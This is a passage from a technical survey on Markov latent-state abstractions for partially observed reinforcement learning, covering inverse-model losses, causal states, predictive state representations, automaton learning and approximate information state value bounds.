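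Actions make weak lumpability more fragile than it is in a plain Markov chain, where the right starting distribution is enough to keep the proportions within each group right. In an MDP, a policy that depends on information the encoder discarded can change those proportions at every step, as the expert in Example 2 does when it matches its action to $w$.

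## How does Markov abstraction carry over from states to histories?

Allen and colleagues defined Markov abstractions for tasks in which the agent sees the complete state. Their definition covers both the latent states an encoder produces and the information it discards. If we apply it unchanged to histories, it rules out nearly every useful encoder, including the belief state.

### The definition for fully observed states

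Here the encoder maps a ground state $x$, the complete state as the agent sees it, to a latent state $z = \phi(x)$. The agent may see only camera images, but Allen and colleagues assume a block process, in which each image can come from only one hidden state. The images are therefore Markov, and the agent needs no history, even though it doesn't know how to decode the hidden state from an image.

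A latent state usually leaves open which ground state the agent is in. An encoder is Markov in their sense if, for every latent policy and any number of earlier steps,

$$P(x_t \mid z_t, a_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-2}, z_{t-2}, \dots) = P(x_t \mid z_t).$$

The latent past must contain no information about what the encoder has discarded. This condition implies ZM, because the next latent state depends on the past only through the ground state and the action. The converse fails because a constant encoder always satisfies ZM, even though the agent's past actions usually contain information about its ground state.

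In the four-state example introduced with the averaged model, the encoder merges the two middle states, $x_1$ and $x_2$, into one latent state $z_B$, and keeps the end states $x_0$ and $x_3$ separate as $z_A$ and $z_C$. Action $a_1$ leads from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and from $x_3$ to $x_2$. Action $a_0$ leads back to the end state on the same side. Under random actions the two middle states are equally likely, so

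$$P(z_A \mid z_B, a_0) = \tfrac12, \qquad P(z_A \mid z_B, a_0, \text{previous step } z_A, a_1) = 1.$$

The previous step shows that the agent is in $x_1$, so the definition fails. Rewards can depend on the past in the same way. In a five-state example from *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, the expected reward in a merged state is 0 or 1 depending on the previous action.

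Allen and colleagues also change the first example so that $a_1$ always leads to $x_1$ or $x_2$ with equal probability. The two states are then equally likely after every path into $z_B$, and the encoder is Markov. But $a_0$ still has different effects in $x_1$ and $x_2$, so an agent that could tell them apart might act differently in each. The definition permits losing this distinction because a latent policy has to treat the two states alike.

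### Two sufficient conditions

Checking the definition directly requires transition probabilities between images, which are hard to estimate. Allen and colleagues prove that two other conditions are enough if they hold for every latent policy. The first concerns the inverse model, which gives the probability of each action given the states before and after it. It must be the same for ground states and latent states:

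$$P(a \mid x, x') = P(a \mid z, z').$$

The second requires equal density ratios:

$$\frac{P(x' \mid z)}{P(x')} = \frac{P(z' \mid z)}{P(z')}.$$

Rearranging the second condition gives $P(x' \mid z', z) = P(x' \mid z')$. Once we know the new latent state, the old one adds no information about the new ground state.

For the proof, we use Bayes' rule to write the transition probabilities in terms of the inverse model. The policy factors cancel because a latent policy acts the same in $x$ as in $z$, which leaves

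$$P(x' \mid z', a, z) = \sum_x \frac{P(a \mid x, x')}{P(a \mid z, z')} \cdot \frac{P(x' \mid x)\, P(x \mid z)}{P(z' \mid z)}.$$

The first fraction is 1 if the inverse models are equal. The rest sums to $P(x' \mid z)/P(z' \mid z)$, which equals $P(x')/P(z') = P(x' \mid z')$ if the density ratios are equal. One earlier step therefore adds no information about the ground state. By induction, longer pasts add none either, because each distribution over ground states can be computed from the one before it.

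The original four-state example shows why the inverse model alone is not enough. Every possible transition identifies the action, in both ground states and latent states, so the inverse models are equal. But an agent that enters $z_B$ from $z_A$ always arrives in $x_1$, which makes up only half of $z_B$ overall. The density ratio for $x_1$ is therefore twice the ratio for $z_B$, and the ratio for $x_2$ is zero. *Uniqueness and Complexity of Inverse MDP Models* (2022) reports more generally that an inverse model and a policy together determine the dynamics of an MDP only sometimes.

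Only half of the converse holds, since a Markov encoder must have equal density ratios but need not have equal inverse models. Allen and colleagues prove that the density ratios are equal by assuming equal inverse models, but summing the main equation of their proof over all actions shows that this assumption is unnecessary. In the hidden-coin example (Example 2 above), the encoder is Markov in their sense but the inverse models differ. Two successive ground states reveal the action exactly, while the latent states leave both actions equally likely if the agent acts at random.

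### Training losses and results from 2021

Allen and colleagues turned each condition into a loss for a neural network. For the inverse model, a network predicts the action from two successive latent states. For the density ratio, a classifier receives pairs of latent states and has to tell consecutive pairs from shuffled ones. If both kinds are equally common and a perfect classifier gives a pair the probability $g$ of being consecutive, then

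$$\frac{g}{1-g} = \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x')}.$$

At $g = 0.8$, for example, the ratio is 4. An optional third term penalizes consecutive latent states that lie more than a set distance apart. The encoder minimizes a weighted sum of the three terms. Training requires neither rewards nor predicted images, and a constant encoder does badly on the first two losses. The data should come from a varied policy, because under a fixed deterministic policy the action can be predicted from the latent state alone.

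The classifier loss is stricter than the theorem's condition because it pushes the ratios to match for every ground state $x$, not just on average over a latent state. Allen and colleagues prove that if this stricter condition holds and the inverse models are equal, the encoder can merge only states with identical transition probabilities. Such an encoder satisfies ZP and could not merge $x_1$ and $x_2$ even in the modified example.

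Their first experiment used a 6 by 6 grid in which the agent saw its position as a noisy image. They trained encoders on random movements without rewards, froze them, and then trained a Q-learning agent on the latent states to reach a goal. Over 300 random seeds, agents with the Markov encoder learned as well as agents given the true coordinates, and better than agents that learned directly from images or used encoders trained to reconstruct or predict pixels. But an encoder trained with the inverse loss alone did about as well, so the experiment does not show that the density ratio is needed in practice. With ten times as much training, the pixel-predicting encoder also caught up.

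The second experiment covered six image-based control tasks with 10 seeds each. Adding the losses to RAD, a strong method based on random image augmentation, sped up learning on four tasks and slowed it on one. Final performance was usually the same.

Learning depended on more than the Markov property. When Allen and colleagues scrambled the labels of the grid positions, agents learned significantly worse, even though the state remained Markov and kept all its information.

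In the control tasks, the encoder received three stacked frames, a short history that the method treated as a complete state. Allen and colleagues left encoders of full histories to future work.

### Replacing ground states with histories

The results in this subsection are derived from the published definitions and do not appear in the paper by Allen and colleagues. Since the whole history is always a Markov state, we can put it in place of the ground state:

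$$P(h_t \mid z_t, a_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, \dots) = P(h_t \mid z_t).$$

Unlike an ordinary state, a history contains its own past. Suppose the agent can reach $z_t$ in two ways, from latent state $u$ with action $a$ or from latent state $v$ with action $b$. Take any history that went through $u$ and $a$. Its probability given $z_t$ is positive, but its probability given $z_t$, $v$ and $b$ is zero, which violates the equation. So at each time step, the latent state must determine the previous latent state and action. These determine the ones before them, and so on back to the start.

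The encoder can discard an observation when it arrives, but it can never remove anything it has stored. If the agent tries every action, the number of latent states is multiplied at each step by at least the number of actions. With four actions, there are over a million latent states after ten steps.

Conversely, if the latent state determines the latent past, conditioning on that past changes nothing, so the equation holds. The definition is therefore too weak for histories as well as too strict, because a list of all past actions satisfies it despite containing no observations. In the T-maze, an agent that uses this list as its latent state never learns the color of the first square and finds the reward half the time.

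Belief states usually fail. In the machine maintenance problem, for example, an inspection that finds the machine working makes the operator certain that it works, no matter how long it had been running, so the new belief doesn't reveal the old one. Even the complete state of an ordinary MDP fails whenever two routes lead to it.

For histories, the two sufficient conditions are also necessary. Because $h' = (h,a,o')$ contains the action, the inverse model for histories gives that action probability 1, so the inverse models are equal only if two successive latent states determine the action. The density ratios are equal only if the new latent state determines the old one, because $P(h' \mid z)$ is zero unless $h'$ passed through $z$. Together, these requirements are equivalent to the definition of Markov abstraction.

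The stricter condition behind the classifier loss rules out any compression. Each history contains the one before it, so only one history can lead to $h'$ in a single step. If that history shared a latent state with another, the ratio $P(h' \mid h)/P(h')$ would be positive for the first and zero for the second, but the condition requires the two ratios to be equal. For a genuine pair the ratio is $1/P(h)$, so if $h$ is one of 1,024 equally likely histories, a perfect classifier gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the pair is genuine. An encoder can lower this loss by storing anything that identifies the run, such as random noise in an early image.

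### Definitions that allow forgetting

Ni and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring only RP and ZM. They describe this as an extension of the earlier definition to partially observed tasks. Belief states meet both requirements because they satisfy RP and ZP, and ZP implies ZM.

The extension does not exactly match the original definition, even for fully observed states. In a task without rewards, a constant encoder satisfies RP and ZM even if past actions reveal a lot about the ground state. Conversely, an encoder that discards a fresh coin toss can be Markov in the original sense but fails RP if the reward depends on the toss. Unlike the original definition, Ni and colleagues' version depends on the reward. Under the original definition, when actions follow a latent policy, the latent past does not help predict the average of any reward that depends on the ground state and action. RP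 covers only one reward function, so it has to be checked again for each new task.

Another way out is to keep the original definition but apply it to the hidden state $s$:

$$P(s_t \mid z_t, a_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, \dots) = P(s_t \mid z_t).$$

A hidden state need not contain information about its past, so the encoder can discard that information. In a block process, when the encoder sees only the current image, the definition for histories is equivalent to the original definition, because the noise in an image is independent of the past given the hidden state. Belief states also satisfy the definition for histories, because all histories with the same belief give the same distribution over hidden states, and averaging over those histories leaves that distribution unchanged.

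ZM follows if Rec also holds, because the latent past does not help predict the next observation, and Rec turns that observation into the next latent state. Without Rec, ZM can fail. Suppose there is only one hidden state, the observations are random, and the latent state is the first observation at steps 1 and 3 but a constant at step 2. The condition holds trivially, but ZM fails because the latent state at step 1 predicts the one at step 3.

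This version cannot be tested, because the agent never observes the hidden state. The result also depends on which hidden states we assume, and several choices can describe the same black box. The whole history is a valid choice of hidden state, and choosing it brings back the rule against forgetting. The condition also doesn't guarantee good decisions, since the encoder in the hidden-coin example satisfies it but halves the reward the agent can get.

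Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo (2022), in *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes*, use the same name for a different condition. Two histories may share a latent state only if the joint probabilities of the next observation and reward are the same for both under every action. This implies RP and OP. Belief states meet the condition if the agent can reach only finitely many. The definition does not include Rec, although the latent MDP they derive from it needs Rec. The late-bit example (Example 3 above) meets the definition but fails ZP. Their learning method guarantees Rec by representing the encoder as a finite automaton.

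### Inverse models for partially observed tasks

Even with complete states, a one-step inverse model can merge states that are far apart but behave alike locally. A multi-step inverse model instead predicts the first action from the current state and the state $k$ steps later, for a range of $k$. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) proves that this method can recover exactly the part of the state that the agent controls.

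*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) lists the assumptions behind the proof. The controlled states and actions must be finite in number, the controlled part must move deterministically, and the background must not react to actions. The largest $k$ must be at least the number of steps needed to get from any controlled state to any other, and the method must pick the encoder with the fewest latent states among those that predict best. The paper also reports that *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) found failures even under these assumptions. For example, the method may fail for every finite $k$ if the controlled part moves periodically. The 2024 paper adds a model that predicts the next latent state to restore the guarantee.

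Wu, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Multi-Step Inverse Models for Representation Learning to Finite-Memory POMDPs*, extend the method to partially observed tasks. They assume that a fixed number of recent observations and actions is enough to identify the controlled part of the state, and that a fixed number of future ones is also enough. The controlled part must again be finite and deterministic, and the policy that gathers the data may depend only on that part.

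They compare three ways of encoding the two ends of a jump from step $t$ to step $t+k$:

- Full history: the encoder reads everything up to each end. If the input includes past actions, the later latent state can simply store the action that the model has to predict, which Wu and colleagues call the "action recorder" problem. Without past actions, the best predictor reduces to a one-step inverse model.
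- Recent windows: the encoder reads a short window before each end. For short jumps, the later window contains the transition at step $t$, and the same problems return.
- Masked: one encoder reads a window before step $t$, and a second reads a window that starts at step $t+k$. The steps between are hidden. The second encoder serves only for training, so the agent never needs to see the future when it acts.

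Wu and colleagues prove that the masked version with past actions recovers the controlled part. They also construct a task in which recent windows fail. The agent moves around a cycle of four positions and sees its state only once every four steps. One-step jumps cannot separate all the states, and jumps of four or more steps carry no information about the first action. The agent therefore needs jumps of two and three steps, but the windows overlap at those lengths.

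The experiments test the methods in mazes where the agent controls its acceleration. A single image doesn't show velocity, and in some mazes curtains hide the agent. The table gives the average error, in percent, when a network estimates the true state from the latent state, with jumps of up to 15 steps.

| Encoder | No curtain | Three curtains | First-person view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 46.8 | 52.6 | 11.4 |
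| Full history | 8.9 | 11.8 | 4.6 |
| Full history with actions | 19.1 | 18.7 | 18.3 |
| Recent windows | 7.3 | 13.6 | 5.3 |
| Recent windows with actions | 3.7 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Masked | 6.6 | 13.1 | 4.9 |
| Masked with actions | 3.4 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

Adding past actions more than doubles the full-history encoder's error in the maze without curtains, but roughly halves the error of the other two methods. When the full-history model with actions only had to predict one step, its error in that maze was 44.3%, almost as high as the error with a single image. The masked method with actions is the most accurate in the first two mazes, but its lead over recent windows is tiny, so the theoretical failure of recent windows may matter little in practice. One of the assumptions also fails in these mazes, because the agent loses all its velocity when it hits a wall and no later observation shows how fast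 it was going.

In a second test, Wu and colleagues hid parts of the images in recorded data from three simulated walking and running tasks. Across five seeds, agents that used the masked encoder with actions outperformed the baselines in almost all cases.

More recent work combines inverse models with models that predict the next latent state. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) shows what the inverse part adds. Suppose that from the same state, action $a_1$ with probability $p$ and action $a_2$ otherwise lead to two different outcomes, and the encoder merges them. Predicting the next latent state is then easy, but the mean squared error of any inverse model is at least

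$$p(1-p)\,\lVert a_1 - a_2 \rVert^2,$$

which is 1 for two equally likely actions of $-1$ and $1$. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026) trains both kinds of model on video without recorded actions, using single frames or short observation histories, so it has to infer the actions as well.

If the assumptions of Wu and colleagues hold, the controlled part satisfies ZP and Rec, because the current controlled state and the action determine the next one. RP holds only if the reward depends on nothing else, but in the T-maze it also depends on where the reward is placed, which the agent's actions never change. The agent's moves can be inferred from its positions alone, so an inverse loss does not train the encoder to remember the color of the first square, which the agent needs to know to find the reward.

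Ivashkov and colleagues observed this kind of information loss in images of a triangle that moved and rotated. They trained a single-frame encoder with a one-step inverse loss and a loss for predicting the next latent state. When the actions controlled only the triangle's position and the rotation was random, the latent state kept the position but lost the orientation. When the actions also controlled the rotation, it kept both.

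## When does a small Markov latent state exist?

The whole history is always an exact latent state, but there are far too many histories. A smaller exact state has to merge some of them, and how many it can merge depends on the environment and on what the state must predict. Some environments with only two hidden states need infinitely many latent states, while others need only two latent states even though an action taken long ago can still matter.

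### Causal states

Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for all future observations, whatever the agent does next. For every number of steps $k$, all actions $a^1,\dots,a^k$ and all observations $o^1,\dots,o^k$,

$$P(o^1,\dots,o^k \mid h_1, a^1,\dots,a^k) = P(o^1,\dots,o^k \mid h_2, a^1,\dots,a^k).$$

Crutchfield and Young introduced causal states in 1989 for processes without actions. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends them to processes with inputs (actions) and outputs (observations). The extended states predict future observations given future actions. If they also had to predict the actions, the grouping of histories into states would depend on the policy as well as the environment.

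Causal states satisfy OP, which is the case $k=1$. They also satisfy Rec. Let $f$ be any sequence of observations after the next one. Leaving out the later actions to keep the formula short, we have

$$P(f \mid h') = \frac{P(o', f \mid h, a)}{P(o' \mid h, a)}.$$

Both probabilities on the right are the same for all histories in a causal state, so these histories move to the same next causal state after the same action and observation. OP and Rec together imply ZP. RP also holds if the reward counts as part of the observation, which we assume from here on.

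Causal states are the coarsest encoder that satisfies OP and Rec. Any such encoder predicts futures of every length as well as the history does, because it can predict one observation, update its latent state, and predict the next. Two histories with the same latent state therefore give the same predictions and belong to the same causal state, so the encoder can split causal states but not merge them. For processes without actions, *Computational Mechanics* proves that causal states are the coarsest of all encoders that predict the future as well as the history does, ignoring sets of histories with probability zero. Among these encoders, causal states also store the least information on average.

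The T-maze has fourteen causal states before the episode ends, one for each hidden state. One can find them by grouping histories that give the same prediction for the next observation, then splitting any group whose histories give different predictions for the next two, and so on. In the corridor, the blue and red histories stay in the same group until the predictions extend far enough to include the reward.

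### When some observations don't matter

Causal states must predict every observation, including those irrelevant to reward. For the robot in a room with a television, they must encode the film's current frame as well as the robot's position. A 90-minute film at 24 frames per second has 129,600 frames. If the room has 20 positions and no two frames are alike, there are about 2.6 million causal states, one for each combination of frame and position, while a self-predictive encoder needs only the 20 positions.

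Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, describe causal states as the coarsest bisimulation of the histories, but their theorem proves only that histories in the same causal state are bisimilar. The converse fails in the television example, where two histories with the same position and different frames are bisimilar but have different causal states.

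### Predictive state representations

In 2001, Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed a different kind of compression, which describes a history by the probabilities of a few possible futures. A test $t$ is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction $p(t \mid h)$ is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions after history $h$. In *Predictive State Representations* (2012), Singh, James and Rudary arrange all predictions in an infinite matrix with one row per history and one column per test. Two histories are in the same causal state exactly when their rows are identical.

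The rank of this matrix is the system's linear dimension. If it is $k$, one can choose $k$ core tests $Q$ whose columns generate all the others. Every test then has a fixed weight vector $m_t$ such that

$$p(t \mid h) = p(Q \mid h)^\top m_t.$$

A predictive state representation (PSR) uses the vector $p(Q \mid h)$ as its latent state. It satisfies Rec, because for each core test $q_i$

$$p(q_i \mid h') = \frac{p(Q \mid h)^\top m_{ao'q_i}}{p(Q \mid h)^\top m_{ao'}},$$

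where $ao'q_i$ is the test that takes action $a$, sees $o'$ and then continues with $q_i$.

The dimension is never larger than the number of hidden states. Given the hidden state $s$, the history adds nothing, so

$$p(t \mid h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, p(t \mid s).$$

The matrix is therefore the product of a matrix of beliefs, with one column per hidden state, and a second matrix, with one row per hidden state. With $n$ hidden states, each factor has rank at most $n$, so their product does too.

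A PSR can also have a smaller dimension than a POMDP of the same system. According to *Efficient Learning and Planning with Compressed Predictive States* (2013), a system of rank $k$ may need more than $k$ hidden states in a POMDP, but it never needs more than $k$ core tests in a PSR. Singh and colleagues cite a system of dimension 3, constructed by Jaeger, that no model with finitely many hidden states can reproduce. PSRs are more flexible because their weights can be negative, unlike the probabilities in a POMDP.

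In *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) give conditions under which the rank of a closely related matrix equals the number of hidden states. For example, random exploration must keep returning to every hidden state, and both the past and the future must carry enough information to tell the hidden states apart. They use this result to recover the hidden transition and observation probabilities from a PSR, so that an agent can plan for a new reward without relearning the model. The method can leave hidden states with identical observation probabilities grouped together. They construct two POMDPs that differ only in how such states behave but give the same observation probabilities under every action sequence, so no data could tell the two POMDPs apart.

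An agent may need only some of the tests, such as those about reward. *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (2014) shows that predicting fewer tests never requires a larger linear dimension. However, the resulting predictions may no longer form a Markov state. If an agent in the T-maze predicts only its next reward, the prediction is zero throughout the corridor for both colors, so it doesn't determine the prediction at the junction.

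Poupart and Boutilier avoided this problem in 2002 by compressing the belief with a matrix $F$. Write the reward as a vector $R$ over hidden states, and let $T^{a,o'}$ be the matrix with entries $P(s',o' \mid s,a)$. As *On the Linear Belief Compression of POMDPs* (2015) sets out, the compression loses nothing if there are smaller $\tilde R$ and $\tilde T^{a,o'}$ such that

$$R = F\tilde R, \qquad T^{a,o'}F = F\,\tilde T^{a,o'}.$$

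The first equation lets the compressed belief $b^\top F$ predict rewards, and the second lets the agent update it. According to *Finding Approximate POMDP solutions Through Belief Compression* (2011), the method finds the smallest suitable subspace and distinguishes only beliefs that differ in value. But the method still keeps track of the television if the robot can see it, because the second equation must hold for each observation separately and the current frame affects which frame comes next. To drop the television, one would first have to remove the film from the observations.

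### A sensor that is right 85% of the time

A small linear dimension doesn't guarantee a small number of latent states. Suppose a treasure is equally likely to be behind the left or right door and never moves. The agent can listen, which yields a reading of "left" or "right" that is correct 85% of the time. It can also open a door, which ends the episode with a reward of 1 if the treasure is there and -10 otherwise.

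Each "left" reading multiplies the odds of "left" by $0.85/0.15 = 17/3$, and each "right" reading divides them by the same number. The belief in "left" therefore depends only on the lead $d$, the number of "left" readings minus the number of "right" readings:

$$b_d = \frac{(17/3)^d}{1 + (17/3)^d}.$$

For leads of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the belief is 0.5, 0.85, 0.970, 0.995 and 0.999. It keeps rising with the lead but never reaches 1. The expected reward for opening the left door, $11b_d - 10$, is therefore different for every lead, so RP alone rules out any encoder with finitely many latent states. The lead itself is an exact latent state, and it has far fewer possible values than the history. After 100 readings there are about $10^{30}$ possible sequences but only 101 possible leads.

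For the readings alone, the linear dimension is 2. The core tests can be "the next reading is left", with probability $p = 0.15 + 0.7b_d$, and "the next reading is right", with probability $1-p$. The probability of two "left" readings in a row is then

$$0.8725\,p - 0.1275\,(1-p),$$

which also shows how a negative weight can arise. The matrix of predictions has rank 2 but infinitely many different rows.

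A few latent states are nevertheless enough to act optimally. At $\gamma = 0.9$, listening again is worth at most 0.9. With a lead of 3, opening the left door is worth 0.940, so the agent should stop listening. With a lead of 2, opening is worth 0.668 and listening again is worth 0.806. The optimal agent therefore opens a door as soon as either side leads by 3. It needs seven latent states: the leads from -2 to 2, "3 or more" and "-3 or less".

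These seven states are not Markov for an agent that keeps listening. Leads of 3 and 4 share a latent state, but from a lead of 3 the next reading moves the agent to a lead of 2 with probability 0.154, while from a lead of 4 the agent always stays in the shared state. ZP therefore fails, even though the two beliefs differ by less than 0.005 and predict nearly the same next reading. How much this matters depends on how much the possible next states differ in value, which the error bounds for merged beliefs take into account.

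The latent states in this example are countable. If the hidden state also changes over time, there may be uncountably many. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) studies a small hidden Markov model (a POMDP without actions) whose causal states form a Sierpinski gasket, a triangle with ever smaller triangular holes. The paper describes infinite sets of causal states as typical of models in which the hidden state and the observation don't determine the next hidden state. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (2017) states that most random processes have uncountably many causal states.

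An agent may need only finitely many latent states even if it has infinitely many possible beliefs. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) describes a hidden Markov model with uncountably many beliefs whose output is a sequence of fair coin tosses. Each toss changes the belief, but every belief gives the same predictions, so there is only one causal state.

### Environments that a finite automaton can track

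If the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, the belief is an exact latent state with finitely many values. In the treasure problem with a perfect sensor, for example, the agent's belief before a door opens can only be 0.5, 0 or 1.

Regular decision processes, which Brafman and De Giacomo introduced in 2019, are a more general finite case. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) defines one by a finite set of automaton states, a starting state, a next-state function $\delta(q,a,o')$, and the probabilities of the next observation for each state $q$ and action $a$. These are OP and Rec with finitely many latent states, so an environment is a regular decision process exactly when it has finitely many causal states. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) gives an equivalent description in which rewards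 and transitions depend on conditions that a finite automaton can check by reading the history. Reward machines are a related model that also uses an automaton, but only their rewards depend on the history.

A finite automaton can store information indefinitely. In one example from *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, the actions and observations are bits. If the number of 1s the agent has played since its last 0 is even, the next observation copies its action. If the number is odd, the next observation is a coin toss. One bit of memory can track whether the number is even. But no fixed-length window of recent steps is always enough, because every action and observation in the window could be 1, whether the number is even or odd.

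### Learning the automaton

Ronca and colleagues learn such an automaton while the agent explores. It reads one action, observation and reward at a time. Its safe nodes are finished states whose outgoing transitions the learner has defined. Its candidate nodes lie at the edge of the known part and have no outgoing transitions yet. Learning proceeds as follows:

1. While the agent is in safe nodes, RMax chooses its actions. RMax is a standard algorithm for MDPs that assumes high rewards wherever it has little data, and so explores those parts.
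2. When the agent reaches a candidate node, it acts uniformly at random until the episode ends.
3. The learner collects what happened after the candidate and uses a statistical test to compare it with what happened after each safe node.
4. If the candidate differs from every safe node, the learner promotes it to a safe node and adds a new candidate for each possible transition out of it.
5. If the candidate matches a safe node, the learner merges them by deleting the candidate and redirecting its incoming transitions.
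6. When the automaton changes, RMax starts again on the new one.

Once a node is safe, the learner stops updating its statistics, because RMax's changing policy would distort later comparisons. Under random actions, every action sequence has positive probability, so two nodes with the same distribution over the rest of the episode give the same predictions for every action sequence and are the same causal state.

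The agent is guaranteed, with probability at least $1-\delta$, to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after a bounded number of episodes, where $\delta$ is a chosen failure probability. The proof divides learning into stages, one for each version of the automaton. In each stage, either RMax finds a policy that is nearly optimal for the whole task, or the agent reaches candidate nodes often enough to promote or merge one.

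The definition behind these results compares only the next observation and reward, and it leaves out Rec. Ronca and colleagues use the same wording in the conference version. A theorem nevertheless states that any encoder that meets the definition is the transition function of an automaton with the same states. The proof defines the transitions from each latent state by following one history in that state. This works only if all histories in a latent state go to the same next latent state when they are extended in the same way, which Rec would guarantee.

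The delayed-bet example (Example 3 above) shows what goes wrong. The latent state at step 1 doesn't contain the bit. Suppose the bit was 0 in the history chosen in the proof. After a bet on 0, the automaton moves to "saw 0, bet on 0" and predicts a certain win. But half the time the bit was 1, in which case the bet loses.

Sometimes no finite automaton exists. In an example that is not from the paper, an agent watches fair coin tosses and can stop at any time. It earns 1 if it has seen equally many heads and tails, and 0 otherwise. Each step also has a small fixed chance of ending the episode, so that no episode runs forever. Two latent states, "equal" and "unequal", are enough to satisfy the definition, but an automaton would have to track the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails, which can grow without limit. The theorem holds if Rec is added to the definition,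 which excludes this environment.

The algorithm itself handles the delayed bet correctly. It compares whole continuations, and a bet on 0 wins after one bit and loses after the other, so it keeps the two bits apart at step 1. After the bet, it can merge the two winning combinations of bit and bet into one state and the two losing combinations into another.

In the experiments, the method worked well when the states had clearly different futures. On an 8 by 8 grid where the agent failed to see its position 20% of the time, it reached optimal behavior after about 500,000 episodes. It also solved corridors with moving enemies up to length 64. In a task where one wrong choice sent the agent back to the start, the method beat a version of itself that explored only at random, because random actions rarely reached the later states.

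Ronca and colleagues' method did poorly on four tasks from earlier work by Abadi and Brafman, and it never converged on some harder versions. They attribute this to low distinguishability, meaning that different states had nearly the same futures. Telling apart two coins whose chances of heads differ by 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 tosses, and the learner has the same problem every time it compares two states. Their method and a rival automaton-learning method by Icarte and coauthors each failed on all of the other's tasks.

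Zhang and colleagues instead trained a recurrent network to predict the next observation and reward, then clustered its latent states into a finite set. They argue that predicting one step ahead is enough to learn causal states. This is right for the recurrent network, because it satisfies Rec by construction. The clustering is not guaranteed to satisfy Rec, since its loss also depends only on predictions of the next observation and reward. In their gridworld, the agent must fetch a key before it can pass through a door. Far from both, the next observation and reward are the same with or without the key, so a cluster could mix the two cases without increasing the loss.

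The clusters kept the necessary information in the two layouts Zhang and colleagues tested. A shortest-path planner that used them earned 0.5 and 0.3, the same as with the true states. Q-learning with a neural network also earned 0.5 and 0.3 on the unclustered latent states, but about -9.5 on both layouts when given only the current observation. On the clusters, Q-learning matched the planner on the first layout but averaged -0.17 on the second. In ten Atari games with half the frames blanked out, they skipped the clustering. Their method had the highest average score in seven games, although the margins of error often overlapped.

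All these methods depend on which actions the data contain. Murjani and Patel give an example in which the first observation is a cue, "left" or "right". The action "wait" always produces a coin toss, and "run" reveals the cue. If the recorded agent only waited, a one-state automaton fits the data as well as an automaton that stores the cue. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two automata, even though the agent visited both cue states.

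Murjani and Patel prove that data can separate two automata only if the policy that collected the data sometimes reaches a pair of states, one in each automaton, and takes an action for which the two states' predictions differ. Their algorithm searches for such a pair and, if the policy never tried the relevant action, can identify the missing action. Earlier guarantees for learning regular decision processes from recorded data assumed that the data could tell the states apart. This assumption failed in three of Murjani and Patel's four test environments, and adding the missing action made it hold in each case.

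## How much is lost when the latent state is not exactly Markov?

Small violations of RP and ZP can leave the agent's reward unchanged or reduce it substantially. The seven-state encoder for the treasure problem fails ZP but still leads to optimal decisions. The constant encoder in the coin game fails only RP, and it halves the agent's reward. An error bound must account for both the size of a violation and how strongly value depends on it.

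### Approximate information states

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues relax RP and ZP by allowing a fixed error in each. Take an encoder $\phi$ and a latent model, which consists of rewards $\hat r(z,a)$ and transition probabilities $\hat P(z' \mid z,a)$. Together they form an $(\epsilon,\delta)$-approximate information state if, for every history and action,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[r \mid h,a] - \hat r(\phi(h),a)\big| \le \epsilon, \qquad d\big(P(\cdot \mid h,a),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid \phi(h),a)\big) \le \delta.$$

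The second condition compares two distributions over the next latent state. The distance $d$ comes from a chosen set $\mathcal F$ of functions on latent states. It is the largest difference between the averages that the two distributions give to any function in the set:

$$d(P,\hat P) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \Big|\sum_{z'} P(z')f(z') - \sum_{z'} \hat P(z')f(z')\Big|.$$

Let $\hat V$ be the optimal value function of the latent model, and let $\kappa$ be the smallest number for which $\hat V/\kappa$ belongs to $\mathcal F$. An error of $\delta$ in the transition probabilities changes the expectation of $\hat V$ at the next latent state by at most $\kappa\delta$.

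For total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, $\kappa$ is the gap between the highest and lowest values of $\hat V$. For the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, $\kappa$ is the steepest slope of $\hat V$. Suppose the latent state is a robot's position and the model always predicts a position one centimeter from the true one. The total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, because the predicted and true positions never coincide. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01 meters. If the value changes by at most 2 per meter, $\kappa\delta$ is 0.02.

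The value bound follows from comparing one step of the real process with one step of the model. Let $V^*(h)$ be the best value available from history $h$, and let $e$ be the largest gap between $V^*(h)$ and $\hat V(\phi(h))$. For any action, there are three sources of error:

- The model's reward is off by at most $\epsilon$.
- The value of the next latent state is off by at most $e$, which counts as $\gamma e$ after discounting.
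- The model's transition probabilities add at most $\gamma\kappa\delta$.

Taking the best action on each side can't increase the gap, so $e \le \epsilon + \gamma e + \gamma\kappa\delta$, which gives

$$\big|V^*(h) - \hat V(\phi(h))\big| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon + \gamma\kappa\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Now let $\pi$ be the latent policy that is optimal in the model. Its value in the model is also $\hat V$, so the same argument shows that its real value $V^\pi(h)$ lies within the same distance of $\hat V(\phi(h))$. Adding the two gaps bounds the loss:

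$$V^*(h) - V^\pi(h) \;\le\; \frac{2(\epsilon + \gamma\kappa\delta)}{1-\gamma}.$$

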